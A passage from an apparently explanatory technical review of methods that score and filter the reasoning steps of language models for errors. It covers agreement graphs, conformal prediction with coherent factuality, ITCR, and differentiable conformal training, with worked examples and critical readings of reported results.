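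On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, this confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.815 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.753 for the ordinary vote share. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 0.840 and 0.793. Intermediate steps therefore contain information that isn't in the vote on final answers. The experiment scored only final answers, so it doesn't show whether a node's weight can identify a wrong step.

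The choice of centrality measure mattered more than having a graph. For Llama on MATH500, Katz centrality, which counts connections at any distance but gives distant ones less weight, reached 0.830. Closeness centrality reached 0.692 on the same kind of graph, well below the plain vote. Wrong matches between steps can also distort the graph. They were the main cause of loops, which appeared in less than 5% of cases and which Zhang and colleagues had to remove.

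If most of the ten solutions contain the same mistake, an agreement graph merges their steps into heavy nodes on a path to the wrong answer, which raises the confidence in that answer. A dependency graph can't reveal the mistake either, but if another check finds it, the graph shows which later steps to doubt.

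## Choosing a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate

Picking a risk-score cutoff by eye gives no guarantee about how many wrong steps will get past it. Conformal prediction uses a few dozen labelled examples to set a cutoff with such a guarantee. Rubin-Toles and colleagues use it to decide which steps of a solution to keep, so that the kept part contains no error in, for example, at least 90% of cases.

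### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the owner of the pen shop has a model that predicts daily sales and wants a margin of error that holds nine days out of ten. She takes 50 past days that she didn't use to build the model and notes how far off the prediction was on each. Then she picks the 46th smallest of the 50 errors. If that is 4 pens, her forecast for the next day is the model's prediction plus or minus 4.

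Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the general recipe. It needs a score $s(x,y)$ that grows as the outcome $y$ fits the input $x$ less well, such as the size of the prediction error. With $n$ labelled examples for calibration and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the cutoff is

$$\hat{q} = \text{the } \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } s(x_1,y_1), \dots, s(x_n,y_n)$$

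where the brackets mean rounding up. For 50 examples and an error rate of 10%, this is $0.9 \times 51 = 45.9$, rounded up to 46. The prediction for a new input is the set of all outcomes that score at most $\hat{q}$. The word "split" refers to dividing the labelled data into one part for building the score and another for setting the cutoff.

The set contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent random draws from one source meet this condition. Steadily rising sales would violate it, because the latest day would tend to have the highest sales.

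Mohri and Hashimoto applied the idea to text. Making a text less specific makes it more likely to be correct, just as widening a forecast's margin does. They treat an output as the set of more specific statements that imply it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes every exact birthplace in Kentucky, including the true one, Sinking Spring Farm. An output is correct if its set contains the truth, so a guarantee that it does is also a guarantee that the output is correct. Their filter widens the set by removing claims, in the extreme case until the output is empty and therefore can't be wrong.

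### Coherent factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto count an output as correct if each remaining claim is true by itself. Rubin-Toles and colleagues call this independent factuality and consider it too weak for reasoning. In one of their examples, 1,000 dollars grows to 1,225 in three years, and the task is to find the interest rate. The filter that checks claims separately removed the formula but kept three lines explaining symbols "in the formula". Those lines are true, but the reader can't see what they refer to.

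Their own standard, coherent factuality, applies to an ordered list of steps $(y_1, \dots, y_k)$. A list meets the standard if every $y_i$ can be deduced from the steps before it, the question and a body of accepted knowledge. Steps 1 to 3 of the pen solution meet it, but adding step 4 makes the list fail because the 44 dollars can't be deduced from any of these sources.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues deliberately leave "deducible" undefined because a step can be obvious to a mathematician but not to a schoolchild. Accepted knowledge also varies with the task. For example, a solution can usually assume that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, unless the task is to prove it. An output can meet the standard without answering the question. "The shop sells 12 pens a day now" is coherently factual on its own, and so is an empty output.

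### From risk scores to a cutoff

The filter first turns each solution into a series of growing sets of steps:

1. List the risk scores of the steps in increasing order, with one extra level below them all.
2. At each level, keep the steps whose risk is at or below it.
3. Drop any kept step that lacks one of its ancestors.

For calibration examples, annotators then judge whether each set is coherently factual. With the support frequencies from the five fresh answers, the pen solution gives these sets:

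| Risk level | Steps kept | Coherently factual? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 1, 3 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | No |

The first bad set appears at 0.8. Call this value the solution's failure risk, $r$. If no set is bad, $r$ is infinite.

No step in this table enters before its ancestors, so the third instruction removes nothing. If step 4 had a risk of 0.9 instead, step 5 would enter without it at level 0.8, and the filter would remove step 5. The failure risk would rise to 0.9, because the wrong 56 dollars in step 5 depends on the wrong 44 dollars in step 4, and the filter keeps step 5 only once step 4 has entered.

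For 50 calibration solutions and an error rate of 10%, Rubin-Toles and colleagues sort the 50 values of $1 - r$ and take the 46th smallest as $\hat{q}$. For a new solution, they return the largest set whose risk level is strictly below $1 - \hat{q}$. This cutoff is the fifth-lowest failure risk $r$ among the calibration solutions, because subtracting from one reverses the order.

Suppose the five lowest failure risks are 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Then $\hat{q}$ is 0.6 and the cutoff is 0.4. For the pen solution, the filter returns steps 1 and 3, so the user learns that the shop sells 12 pens now and will sell 14 later. The filter removes both wrong steps, but it also removes step 2, which is correct, because its risk is exactly 0.4. If the fifth-lowest failure risk were 0.8, the filter would also keep step 2.

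### Why the error rate holds

Let $r_{51}$ be the failure risk of a new solution, which nobody knows because nobody has labelled it. If $r_{51}$ is at or above the cutoff, the returned set is coherently factual, since no bad set appears below $r_{51}$. A bad output therefore requires $r_{51}$ to be lower than the fifth-lowest of the 50 calibration values. That would put the new solution among the five lowest of all 51. If the 51 solutions are exchangeable, each is equally likely to hold any place in the order, so

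$$P(\text{bad output}) \le \frac{5}{51} \approx 0.098$$

This is just under the permitted 10%. Ties can only make bad outputs rarer, because the new value must be strictly below the cutoff.

The guarantee depends only on rank order, so it holds even if steps rated risky aren't wrong more often or the graph contains errors. But the new solution must be produced in the same way as the calibration solutions, with the same kind of question, model, temperature, and prompts for splitting and marking. A cutoff set on GPT-4's solutions to competition problems has no guaranteed error rate on another model's word problems. Trying several scoring rules on the calibration examples and keeping the best also weakens the guarantee, because the chosen rule may suit those examples better than new ones.

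The number of examples limits how low the guaranteed error rate can be. With 50 examples, the cutoff is the second-lowest failure risk for an error rate of 5% and the lowest for 2%. An error rate of 1% would require a cutoff stricter than all 50 values, so the filter could only return nothing. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore state their guarantee for error rates of at least $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of examples.

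### An average over many outputs

The guarantee concerns the share of outputs without a bad step. It doesn't mean that each step in an output has a 90% chance of being right. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) calls this property marginal coverage, because it holds on average over both the new examples and the calibration examples.

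The average over new examples can hide a much higher error rate on hard questions. If four fifths of the questions are easy and 98% of their outputs are error-free, the filter reaches 90% overall even if only 58% of the outputs for hard questions are error-free.

The guarantee is an average over random draws of the calibration examples, so a filter calibrated only once can miss the target. Suppose the 50 examples are independent draws, no failure risks tie, and every solution with a failure risk below the cutoff produces a bad output. Then about 11% of calibration sets give a filter whose long-run share of error-free outputs is below 85%. Mohri and Hashimoto saw such variation when they split their 50-example datasets in half at random 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The share of error-free outputs averaged close to the target, but its standard deviation was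 about 0.09, partly because each test used only 25 examples.

### Which parts rely on the graph

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also prove that the share of coherently factual outputs is at most $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$, or about 92% in this case. Without an upper bound, a filter could meet a 90% target by deleting so much that nearly every output is free of errors.

The upper bound also requires that the failure risks not tie, that every solution contain an error, and that every graph be an approximate deducibility graph, in which a step's ancestors are enough to justify it and adding steps never repairs a bad set. The second condition fails for GPT-4 on MATH problems, where most solutions contain no error. Rubin-Toles and colleagues note that the upper bound still holds approximately if the share of solutions with errors exceeds $\alpha$.

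A corrected version of the pen solution shows why the graph needs the right edges. Step 4 now gives 42 dollars a day and step 5 a weekly rise of 42. Two of the five fresh answers compute the daily total, so step 4 has a risk of 0.6. Four of the five end in a weekly rise of 42, so step 5 has a risk of 0.2. If the graph had no edges, the set at level 0.2 would be steps 1, 3 and 5, which jumps from pen counts to a weekly figure. An annotator who finds the jump too large would record a failure risk of 0.2, although the whole solution is correct. Failure risks that are too low push the cutoff down, so the filter deletes more than necessary. With the right edges, step 5 can't enter a set without steps 2 and 4, so no bad set appears.

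The graph also affects silver labels, which take less work to collect than gold labels. For gold labels, annotators judge whole sets of steps directly, without using the graph. This can be a lot of work because a solution with $k$ steps has $2^k$ possible sets, although one scoring rule produces at most $k+1$ of them. For silver labels, annotators judge each step once, deciding whether it would be true if all its ancestors were true. A set then counts as good if it contains every ancestor of its steps and the annotators answered "yes" for every step in it. In the graph without edges, silver labels would accept the set of steps 1, 3 and 5 of the corrected solution because each step is true, but a strict gold annotator would not accept it.

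Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, object that the framework "assumes access to ground-truth logical dependencies" that may not be available. This is mistaken for the lower bound. With gold labels, the error rate holds for any graph without cycles, even a random one, because the annotators judge the sets that the filter would return. The objection is stronger for the upper bound and for silver labels, but even there an approximate deducibility graph is enough. Mo and colleagues use Claude to draw much the same kind of graph for their own method.

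### Results on MATH and FELM

For MATH, Rubin-Toles and colleagues used GPT-4 solutions that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected, with 50 calibration examples, and gave the dataset both silver and gold labels. When they set cutoffs with silver labels and checked the outputs against gold labels, the share of coherently factual outputs stayed within both bounds. This is good evidence that the silver labels, which take less work to produce, were adequate on these problems.

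The filter reached about 90% factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. An output can be factual in this sense without answering the user's question. At the 10% error setting, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the filter that judges claims separately.

That separate filter missed its targets when annotators applied the coherent standard, because it often kept a step but removed another that the step needed. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried repairing its outputs by dropping every step that was missing an ancestor, but the result often overshot the target. Because the repair removes further errors after the cutoff is set, it kept fewer claims at a given target than calibrating on the repaired sets from the start.

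GPT-4o also graded coherent outputs more accurately. It checked filtered GPT-4 solutions for errors, using only cases where the two filters had returned different, non-empty outputs. On the coherent outputs, 17% of its verdicts were false alarms and 2% were missed errors, compared with 32% and 5% on the others. GPT-4o probably flagged gaps in the reasoning as mistakes. People might do the same, but Rubin-Toles and colleagues left tests with human readers to later work.

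In a further experiment, they gave the filtered steps back to the model with the question and asked it to complete the solution. Without filtered steps, 28% of its solutions had contained an error. The error rates after re-prompting were:

| Error setting of the filter | Starting from coherent steps | Starting from separately filtered steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10.88% | 16.56% |
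| 15% | 14% | 18.84% |

With coherent starting steps, each stricter setting lowered the error rate. With separately filtered steps, tightening the setting from 15% to 10% lowered it slightly, but at 5% it rose almost to the level without filtered steps. At that setting, separate filtering probably removes so many premises that the model has little to reason from. The experiment doesn't compare filtering with a vote among the five fresh answers that the scoring already produced, so it doesn't show that filtering is the best use of the extra computation.

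Results on FELM, which has only silver labels, show some miscalibration. Rubin-Toles and colleagues suggest that wrong graphs or the missing gold labels could explain it. But they used silver labels both to set the cutoff and to test it, so the lower bound applies to whatever the labels measure, even if the graphs are wrong. Wrong graphs can't break the upper bound in such a test either, because a set containing a "no" stays bad however many steps one adds. Chance, tied scores or too few solutions with errors seem more likely causes.

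### What high coverage can cost

Even a useless score can meet the coverage guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of scores that are random noise. The prediction sets still contain the correct answer at the guaranteed rate, but only because each set is a large random sample of all possible answers. When the cutoff is used to filter text, a useless score can meet the guarantee by removing almost everything from the output.

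Rubin-Toles and colleagues point out that a filter could meet the guarantee by returning an empty output for some questions at random. If 28% of solutions contain an error, doing this for 64% of questions lowers the error rate to 10%. This filter needs no step scores and keeps about 36% of the steps. Their own filter keeps close to 80% at the same error rate, so the scores and the graph together contribute information. Coverage alone could not have shown this, because both filters meet the target.

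Retention falls quickly once a few errors have full support. If a calibration solution contains a wrong step that all five fresh answers repeat, and all the step's ancestors also have full support, the solution's failure risk is 0. At the 10% setting, five such solutions among the 50 lower the cutoff to 0, and the filter then returns an empty output for every new question, however good the solution. At the 5% setting, two are enough. Breaking ties reduces this problem because some correct steps then have slightly lower risks than the shared mistakes. Descendant weighting can also help when later steps are doubtful. With it, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reached arbitrarily high factuality on MATH while keeping at least 40% of all claims.

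*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports larger losses from filtering. On 202 MATH problems with solutions by GPT-5-mini, 81.2% of which were fully correct, filtering with frequency-based scores removed up to 60% of the true claims at error rates below 10%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, whose retention figures count all claims, including wrong ones that the filter should remove.

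In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues ran the Rubin-Toles filter on a question-answering dataset, where it kept an average of only 17% of the steps and left many outputs empty. They use this result to argue for a second target, no-miss coverage, which requires the filter to keep every correct step in at least $1-\alpha$ of outputs. The filter may keep some wrong steps too, but it should keep as few steps as it can. If step 5 of the pen solution counts as wrong, the smallest set that meets this target is steps 1 to 3. A cutoff that is too loose would also keep steps 4 and 5 but still meet the target. No-miss coverage suits a user who plans to check the steps and mainly wants to avoid losing correct ones.

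## Learning how to combine step scores

Fixed rules such as the maximum and the mean need no labelled examples. Conformal calibration needs labelled solutions anyway, so we can also use some of those solutions to learn a better rule. Two methods from 2026 do this. Wang and colleagues learn a single risk score for a partly written solution and use it to decide when the model should stop. Hittesdorf and colleagues keep the filter of Rubin-Toles and colleagues but learn each step's score.

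### Summarising a partial solution

Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning (ITCR), the method of Wang and colleagues, scores the whole partial solution each time the model adds a step. It summarises the frequency scores so far by their mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, and the shape of the dependency graph by a few numbers called eigenvalues. With the support frequencies from the five fresh answers, the pen solution gives:

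| Steps so far | Wrong step? | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum | Maximum | First eigenvalue above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1–4 | Yes | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1–5 | Yes | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.69 |

The eigenvalues come from the normalised graph Laplacian,

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $A$ has a 1 for each pair of linked steps, and $D$ has each step's number of links on its diagonal. (The last column assumes that ITCR ignores the direction of the edges, as the usual definition does.) For a connected graph, the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The next one is low if the graph is long and thin, and higher if it is well connected. Step 5 links to both step 2 and step 4, which closes the pen graph into a ring and raises the value to 0.69. A plain chain of five steps would have 0.29.

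In a chain of $n$ steps, this value is $1 - \cos(\pi/(n-1))$, so it depends only on the number of steps. Nine tenths of the GSM8K solutions that Wang and colleagues examined were chains, and for those solutions the eigenvalues reflect only length.

The summary also loses the position of the doubtful step. Swapping the frequency scores of two steps changes none of the features, so they are the same whether a score of 0.2 belongs to a first step that everything relies on or to a side calculation. If all five samples repeat a mistake, the wrong chain gets full support and has the same features as a fully supported correct chain of the same length.

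A small neural network with 64 hidden units then learns from labelled examples to predict whether a partial solution contains a wrong step. The training loss gives hard examples more weight than easy ones. An example gets 1% of its ordinary weight if the network assigns probability 0.9 to the correct label, and 25% if it assigns 0.5. Wang and colleagues use 30% of the solutions for training, 35% for calibration and 35% for testing.

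### Two targets and two cutoffs

For a partial solution $U$ with $|U|$ steps, ITCR computes

$$S(U) = 1 - \sigma(f(U)) + \lambda |U|$$

where $f(U)$ is the network's output, $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is a penalty per step. The model keeps writing as long as $S$ is at or below a cutoff. When a new step pushes $S$ above it, ITCR drops that step and stops.

The formula only works if the network gives high values to sound partial solutions, which is presumably how Wang and colleagues trained it. Their name for $f$, a "factuality uncertainty" function, suggests instead that it rises with doubt. If it did, a doubtful solution would get a low $S$, because the formula subtracts $f$, and the model would carry on.

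The first target, no-false coverage, requires that the output contain no wrong step. To set its cutoff, Wang and colleagues record $S$ at the first wrong step in each calibration solution that contains one. With 50 such solutions and an error rate of 10%, the cutoff should be the fifth-lowest of these values. The appendix proof uses the fifth-largest instead, which is almost certainly a mistake, because that cutoff would let a wrong step through in about nine out of ten flawed solutions and contradicts both the low quantile in the main text and the measured coverage.

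Because the calibration uses only flawed solutions, this guarantee holds for 90% of flawed solutions. That is stricter than the guarantee of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, which holds for 90% of all solutions. If 28% of solutions contain an error, at most 2.8% of outputs should contain a wrong step.

The second target, no-miss coverage, requires the output to contain every correct step. Wang and colleagues record $S$ when the last correct step is added to the output, and use a high quantile of these values as the cutoff.

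### Why the score has to rise

Suppose the learned part of $S$ is 0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.65 after steps 1 to 5 of the pen solution. It falls at step 3 because a well-supported step lowers the network's uncertainty estimate. If step 5 counts as wrong, the last correct step is step 3, where the value is 0.20. With a no-miss cutoff of 0.25, the model stops at step 2, where the value is 0.30. ITCR therefore loses two correct steps, even though the value at step 3 is below the cutoff.

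The penalty prevents this if $\lambda$ is at least as large as the biggest fall per added step. With $\lambda = 0.10$, the five scores become 0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 1.00 and 1.15, which never fall. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ at a high quantile of the falls in the calibration data. In their test on MATH, the share of solutions with a falling score dropped to zero as they raised $\lambda$ past that range. Their theorem requires a bound that holds for every possible solution, so this result is good evidence that the condition holds, but not proof.

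No-false coverage doesn't need the penalty under this stopping rule. The output can contain a wrong step only if $S$ was within the cutoff at the first wrong step, so the values of $S$ before and after that step don't matter. The published proof uses a rising score, but it defines the output as the last partial solution within the cutoff, which is a different rule if $S$ can fall.

The penalty also makes long solutions look risky. With $\lambda = 0.10$ and a cutoff of 0.6, the model stops after five steps of a correct ten-step solution whose learned risk stays at 0.10 throughout. The highest learned risk so far would also be a score that never falls, and it would stay at 0.10 for this solution. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a similar repair for loss functions, replacing each loss with the largest loss at that cutoff or any higher one.

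Testing the cutoffs directly removes the need for a rising score. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tries a fixed list of cutoffs on labelled data, certifies each one whose error rate is low enough with high confidence, and stops at the first failure. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) applies this kind of test to a whole stopping procedure, including a scorer that updates itself while the model reasons. These tests are stricter than the conformal method. With 50 examples, a 10% error limit and 90% confidence, a binomial test accepts at most one bad output, while the conformal cutoff can allow four. In return, the error limit holds for at least 90% of calibration sets, rather than only on average across them.

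### The learned rule against the maximum

Wang and colleagues also ran ITCR with the maximum, mean or sum of the step risks in place of the learned function. They used MATH, GSM8K and a set of world-knowledge questions (QA). At the 10% no-false setting, the share of steps kept was as follows, with the share of outputs free of wrong steps in brackets:

| Rule | GSM8K | QA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
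| Learned | 26.9% (92.1%) | 25.3% (89.9%) | 34.8% (90.8%) |
| Maximum | 25.1% (94.9%) | 18.4% (91.1%) | 35.7% (94.2%) |
| Mean | 17.3% (95.7%) | 16.3% (92.5%) | 22.8% (94.5%) |
| Sum | 2.7% (99.7%) | 4.9% (96.9%) | 1.8% (99.1%) |

They claim the learned rule is the most efficient on every dataset, target and error rate, but on MATH the maximum kept slightly more steps and had fewer bad outputs. The difference in steps kept is far too small to matter, since the standard deviations over 100 random splits appear to be 16 points for the learned rule and 32 for the maximum. On GSM8K, the learned rule led by less than two points, and the maximum was well above its coverage target, possibly because ties are common with five samples.

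The learned rule has a clearer lead on QA. On GSM8K, at the 5% setting, it kept 18.1% of the steps, against 11.0% for the maximum. But the lead on QA depended on the classifier. ITCR kept 16.5% with a random forest and 18.7% with a support vector machine instead of the neural network, about the same as the maximum.

The 5% results on MATH show how much a small shortfall in coverage can matter. The maximum kept 32.9% of the steps and the learned rule kept 21.7%. Wang and colleagues accepted nothing below 94% coverage for a 95% target, so they excluded the maximum, which had 93.8%, from the comparison and included the learned rule, which had 94.3%.

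The sum does badly because the cutoff comes from the flawed solutions with the lowest scores. If one of them starts with a wrong step whose risk is 0.2, its sum at that point is only 0.2. With a cutoff that low, a correct solution whose first two steps each have a risk of 0.2 stops after one step, whereas the maximum would let it continue.

None of these runs multiplied the step scores together. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Response* filters using a product of scores from an ensemble of models, and reports higher retention than its baselines. A product of step scores isn't the probability that every step is correct, but calibration doesn't require it to be.

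For no-miss coverage at the 10% setting, the learned rule removed only 4.1% of the steps on GSM8K, 6.6% on MATH and 10.3% on QA. On average, about half a wrong step remained per solution. At the 5% setting on MATH, both the maximum and the learned rule met the target, but the maximum removed 11.7% of the steps and the learned rule 3.4%, which is a second exception to the claim of best efficiency.

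### Rewriting doubtful steps

Wang and colleagues also tested whether ITCR improves final answers. When the score crosses the cutoff, the model rewrites the latest step, keeps the earlier ones and continues instead of stopping. The comparison method applies the Rubin-Toles filter after the model has finished the solution.

They report the share of wrong answers that a method corrected minus the share of right answers that it spoiled. ITCR's average over six tests was 18.77 points. (They present this as its lead over the comparison method, but it is ITCR's own average. The lead is about 65 points.) The two shares have different denominators, so a positive difference doesn't always mean more right answers. The published percentages imply these counts:

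| Model and test | Questions | Right at first | Corrected by ITCR | Spoiled by ITCR | Right after ITCR | Right after the later filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 500 | 257 | 105 | 42 | 320 | 106 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GSM8K | 50 | 23 | 10 | 4 | 29 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, GSM8K | 50 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 50 | 26 | 5 | 1 | 30 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, MATH | 50 | 9 | 18 | 2 | 25 | 7 |
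| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, MATH | 50 | 38 | 2 | 1 | 39 | 20 |

For DeepSeek on GSM8K, ITCR corrected 59% of the wrong answers and spoiled 45% of the right ones. Wang and colleagues report this as a gain of 13 points, but the number of right answers fell from 33 to 28. With a different prompt, the same model's right answers rose from 15 to 28 out of 50, so the fall may be due to chance or to the prompt. The strongest result is for Llama on 500 questions, where ITCR corrected 105 answers and spoiled 42.

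Even there, the baseline is weak. The original answers come from a policy that makes the model rethink steps at random, and Llama got only 51% of them right. PaLM-540B got 56.5% on GSM8K with greedy decoding in 2022. Qwen got 9 of 50 MATH problems right while a smaller model got 38, which also suggests a problem with the baseline, such as a length limit or a required answer format. Comparing the method with ordinary solving, or with a vote among five answers, would be more informative.

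The results for the later filter are surprisingly poor. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues had a model complete its solution from coherent filtered steps, errors fell from 28% to about 11%. Here the filter more than halved Llama's number of correct answers. Perhaps it often removed the final answer and the model failed to recover it.

Wang and colleagues also don't make clear what they compared the answers with. They describe the answer they marked against as "obtained via randomized rethinking". If they mean this literally, the test measures agreement with another output of the model, not correctness. But they may have meant the phrase to describe the original answers, which do come from random rethinking.

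Wang and colleagues used another small test to support the no-miss target. On 59 GSM8K questions where at most three steps preceded the first error, they report a gain of 6.0 points with the no-miss cutoff, which corresponds to 31 right answers, and 2.4 points with the no-false cutoff, which corresponds to 30.

The coverage guarantee probably doesn't extend to rewritten solutions, because the calibration covers only stopping. ITCR also saves few tokens compared with the later filter, because both methods have to score the steps. It used about 8% fewer for Llama and Qwen and less than 1% fewer for DeepSeek.

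### What the frequency scores contribute

Wang and colleagues replaced the combining rule and the type of classifier, but in no run did they remove the frequency scores or replace them with another signal. ITCR's results could therefore come from the frequency scores, the shape of the graph, the penalty per step or some mixture of these. (How they drew the samples behind the scores is itself ambiguous.)

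The maximum does fairly well using only the steps' frequency scores, which suggests that the scores carry useful information. But the learned rule's lead over the maximum could be due to length. The maximum and the sum never decrease as a solution grows, so they need no penalty. If Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ for each rule from the decreases in that rule's own score, as they seem to have done, the learned rule had a length term that the maximum lacked.

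Training the network on the graph features alone would help to settle this, as would shuffling the frequency scores between solutions. Comparing the frequency scores with stated confidence would have taken little extra work, because the prompt already has the model rate its confidence in each step. ITCR then overwrites that rating with the frequency score.

### Making the filter differentiable

Hittesdorf and colleagues' method, Differentiable Coherent Factuality (DCF), learns the step scores themselves by gradient descent. Gradient descent relies on small changes in a score changing the result, but with an ordinary filter most small changes have no effect. Raising a step's risk from 0.41 to 0.42 changes nothing unless the cutoff lies between the two, in which case the filter removes the whole step.

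During training, DCF replaces each hard decision with a smooth one. A step with risk $r_v$ gets a soft value for passing the cutoff $\tau$:

$$p_v = \sigma\left(\frac{\tau - r_v}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ controls the smoothness. With $T = 0.1$ and a cutoff of 0.5, step 2 of the pen solution (risk 0.4) gets 0.73 and step 4 (risk 0.8) gets 0.05. As $T$ approaches zero, the values approach 1 and 0.

The hard filter also drops any step that lacks an ancestor. DCF imitates this with a weighted geometric mean of the step's own value and those of its ancestors. A product would penalise long chains. Five values of 0.9 multiply to 0.59, while their geometric mean is 0.9. But when the smoothing is strong, the mean penalises a low value less than the hard filter does. Four values of 0.9 and one of 0.05 give about 0.5, although the hard filter would remove the step.

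DCF smooths the calibration in the same way. For each solution, it replaces the highest cutoff that lets no wrong step through with a weighted average that favors high cutoffs with few violations. A smooth version of sorting then gives the cutoff for the whole set. In each round, one part of the training data sets this cutoff and the other part measures the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v} y_{i,v}\, q_{i,v}$$

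Here $N$ is the number of solutions in the second part, $y_{i,v}$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and $q_{i,v}$ is the final soft value for keeping the step. The loss rewards keeping correct steps. It needs no separate term for wrong steps, because a wrong step with a low risk lowers the cutoff, and the filter then removes correct steps elsewhere.

After training, Hittesdorf and colleagues put the learned scores into the original hard filter. They prove that the smooth filter used in training converges to the hard one as the smoothing vanishes, and in a test the two agreed on at least 90% of claims. But that test used $T = 0.01$, while the main MATH runs used 0.1 or 1.0. The guarantee doesn't depend on this agreement, but the smooth filter may have matched the hard one less closely in those runs than in the test.

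The scorer is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of each step. On MATH it uses 30 features, including the frequency score, the step's position in the graph, the problem's topic, and GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether the step fits its ancestors.

### What the learned scores keep

Hittesdorf and colleagues used 202 MATH problems, whose solutions averaged 7.3 claims, and 710 FELM problems, whose solutions averaged 4.0. The baseline is the same filter with frequency scores and descendant weighting, and they tuned the strength of the weighting for each error rate.

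| Error setting | MATH: claims kept, frequency | MATH: claims kept, learned | FELM: share kept, frequency | FELM: share kept, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.73 | 1.76 | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| 5% | 1.44 | 2.31 | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| 6% | 1.74 | 3.56 | 49.2% | 48.1% |
| 8% | 2.31 | 3.69 | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 5.99 | 68.9% | 71.2% |

The headline gain of 141% comes from the 3% setting on MATH, where DCF kept 1.76 claims and the frequency baseline kept 0.73. DCF's coverage there was 96.55%, just short of the 97% target, and it still removed about three quarters of the claims. At the four settings where DCF met its target on MATH (5% to 8%), the gains were 60% to 105%. The baseline's 0.73 claims are only 10% of the average 7.3, which implies a larger loss than the 60% of true claims that Hittesdorf and colleagues give as the maximum.

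On FELM, the largest gain was at the 1% setting, where the share of claims kept rose from 11.1% to 17.9%, a relative increase of 61%. But according to the limitations section, DCF rejects all claims at that setting, so one of the two statements must be wrong for at least some runs. At settings from 6% to 8%, DCF kept fewer claims than the frequency baseline. Its coverage was higher than necessary, so a better-placed cutoff might have kept more.

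The size of the gains on MATH also depends on the baseline run. In a second comparison, a tuned frequency baseline kept 2.21 claims at the 10% setting, not 3.33.

Hittesdorf and colleagues don't specify which examples set the final cutoff. They trained on 70% of the problems and used 15% each for validation and testing. On MATH, 15% is about 30 problems, but setting a cutoff for a 3% error rate requires at least 33. The cutoff may therefore have relied on training problems, where fitted scores tend to look better than on new ones. This would weaken the guarantee, although measured coverage on MATH never fell more than half a percentage point below its target for error rates set between 3% and 10%.

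Hittesdorf and colleagues found that learning alone wasn't enough. When they trained XGBoost, a standard classifier, on the same features and used its scores in the same filter, the filter kept almost nothing at strict settings. This is probably because the cutoff depends on the few wrong steps with the lowest risk scores, so a few confident mistakes can make it too strict even if the classifier is usually right. ITCR also trains an ordinary classifier before calibration and might benefit from training through the filter, although it classifies partial solutions rather than single steps.

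Higher retention also doesn't mean the scores better separate right steps from wrong ones. At the 9% setting on MATH, DCF kept twice as many claims as the baseline even though wrong claims received slightly safer scores than true ones on average. Part of the gain may come from recognising broken solutions. Hittesdorf and colleagues labelled entirely invented solutions as incoherent, and note that this influences the graph features. They warn that the learned scores may not carry over to reasoning that is well structured but wrong.

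## How well frequency scores track wrong steps

A direct test of a frequency score would score steps that people have labelled right or wrong, then report the AUROC and a calibration curve. Such results seem to be much less common for steps than for final answers, which Arana and colleagues and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* scored. Meeting a coverage target doesn't show that a score identifies wrong steps, since even a useless score can meet one. The tests that use step labels each measure something slightly different.

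### Support frequency against other signals

Hittesdorf and colleagues compared support frequency with two other features. They ran the Rubin-Toles filter with each feature as its only score, tuned the descendant weighting for each, and counted the steps the filter kept. The MATH test covers about 1,500 steps from solutions by GPT-5-mini, and the FELM test covers about 2,800 steps. The frequency scores go up to 5, so they probably drew five samples per question.

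Neither of the rival features depends on whether a step is true. Position is the step's number in the solution. Connectivity is a graph measure called reachability, which apparently counts the steps that one can reach from a given step by following edges. The average number of steps kept per solution was:

| Data and error setting | Frequency | Position | Connectivity | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
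| MATH, 3% | 0.47 | 0.93 | 1.60 | 1.76 |
| MATH, 5% | 1.04 | 1.41 | 2.16 | 2.31 |
| MATH, 10% | 2.21 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 5.99 |
| FELM, 3% | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.46 |
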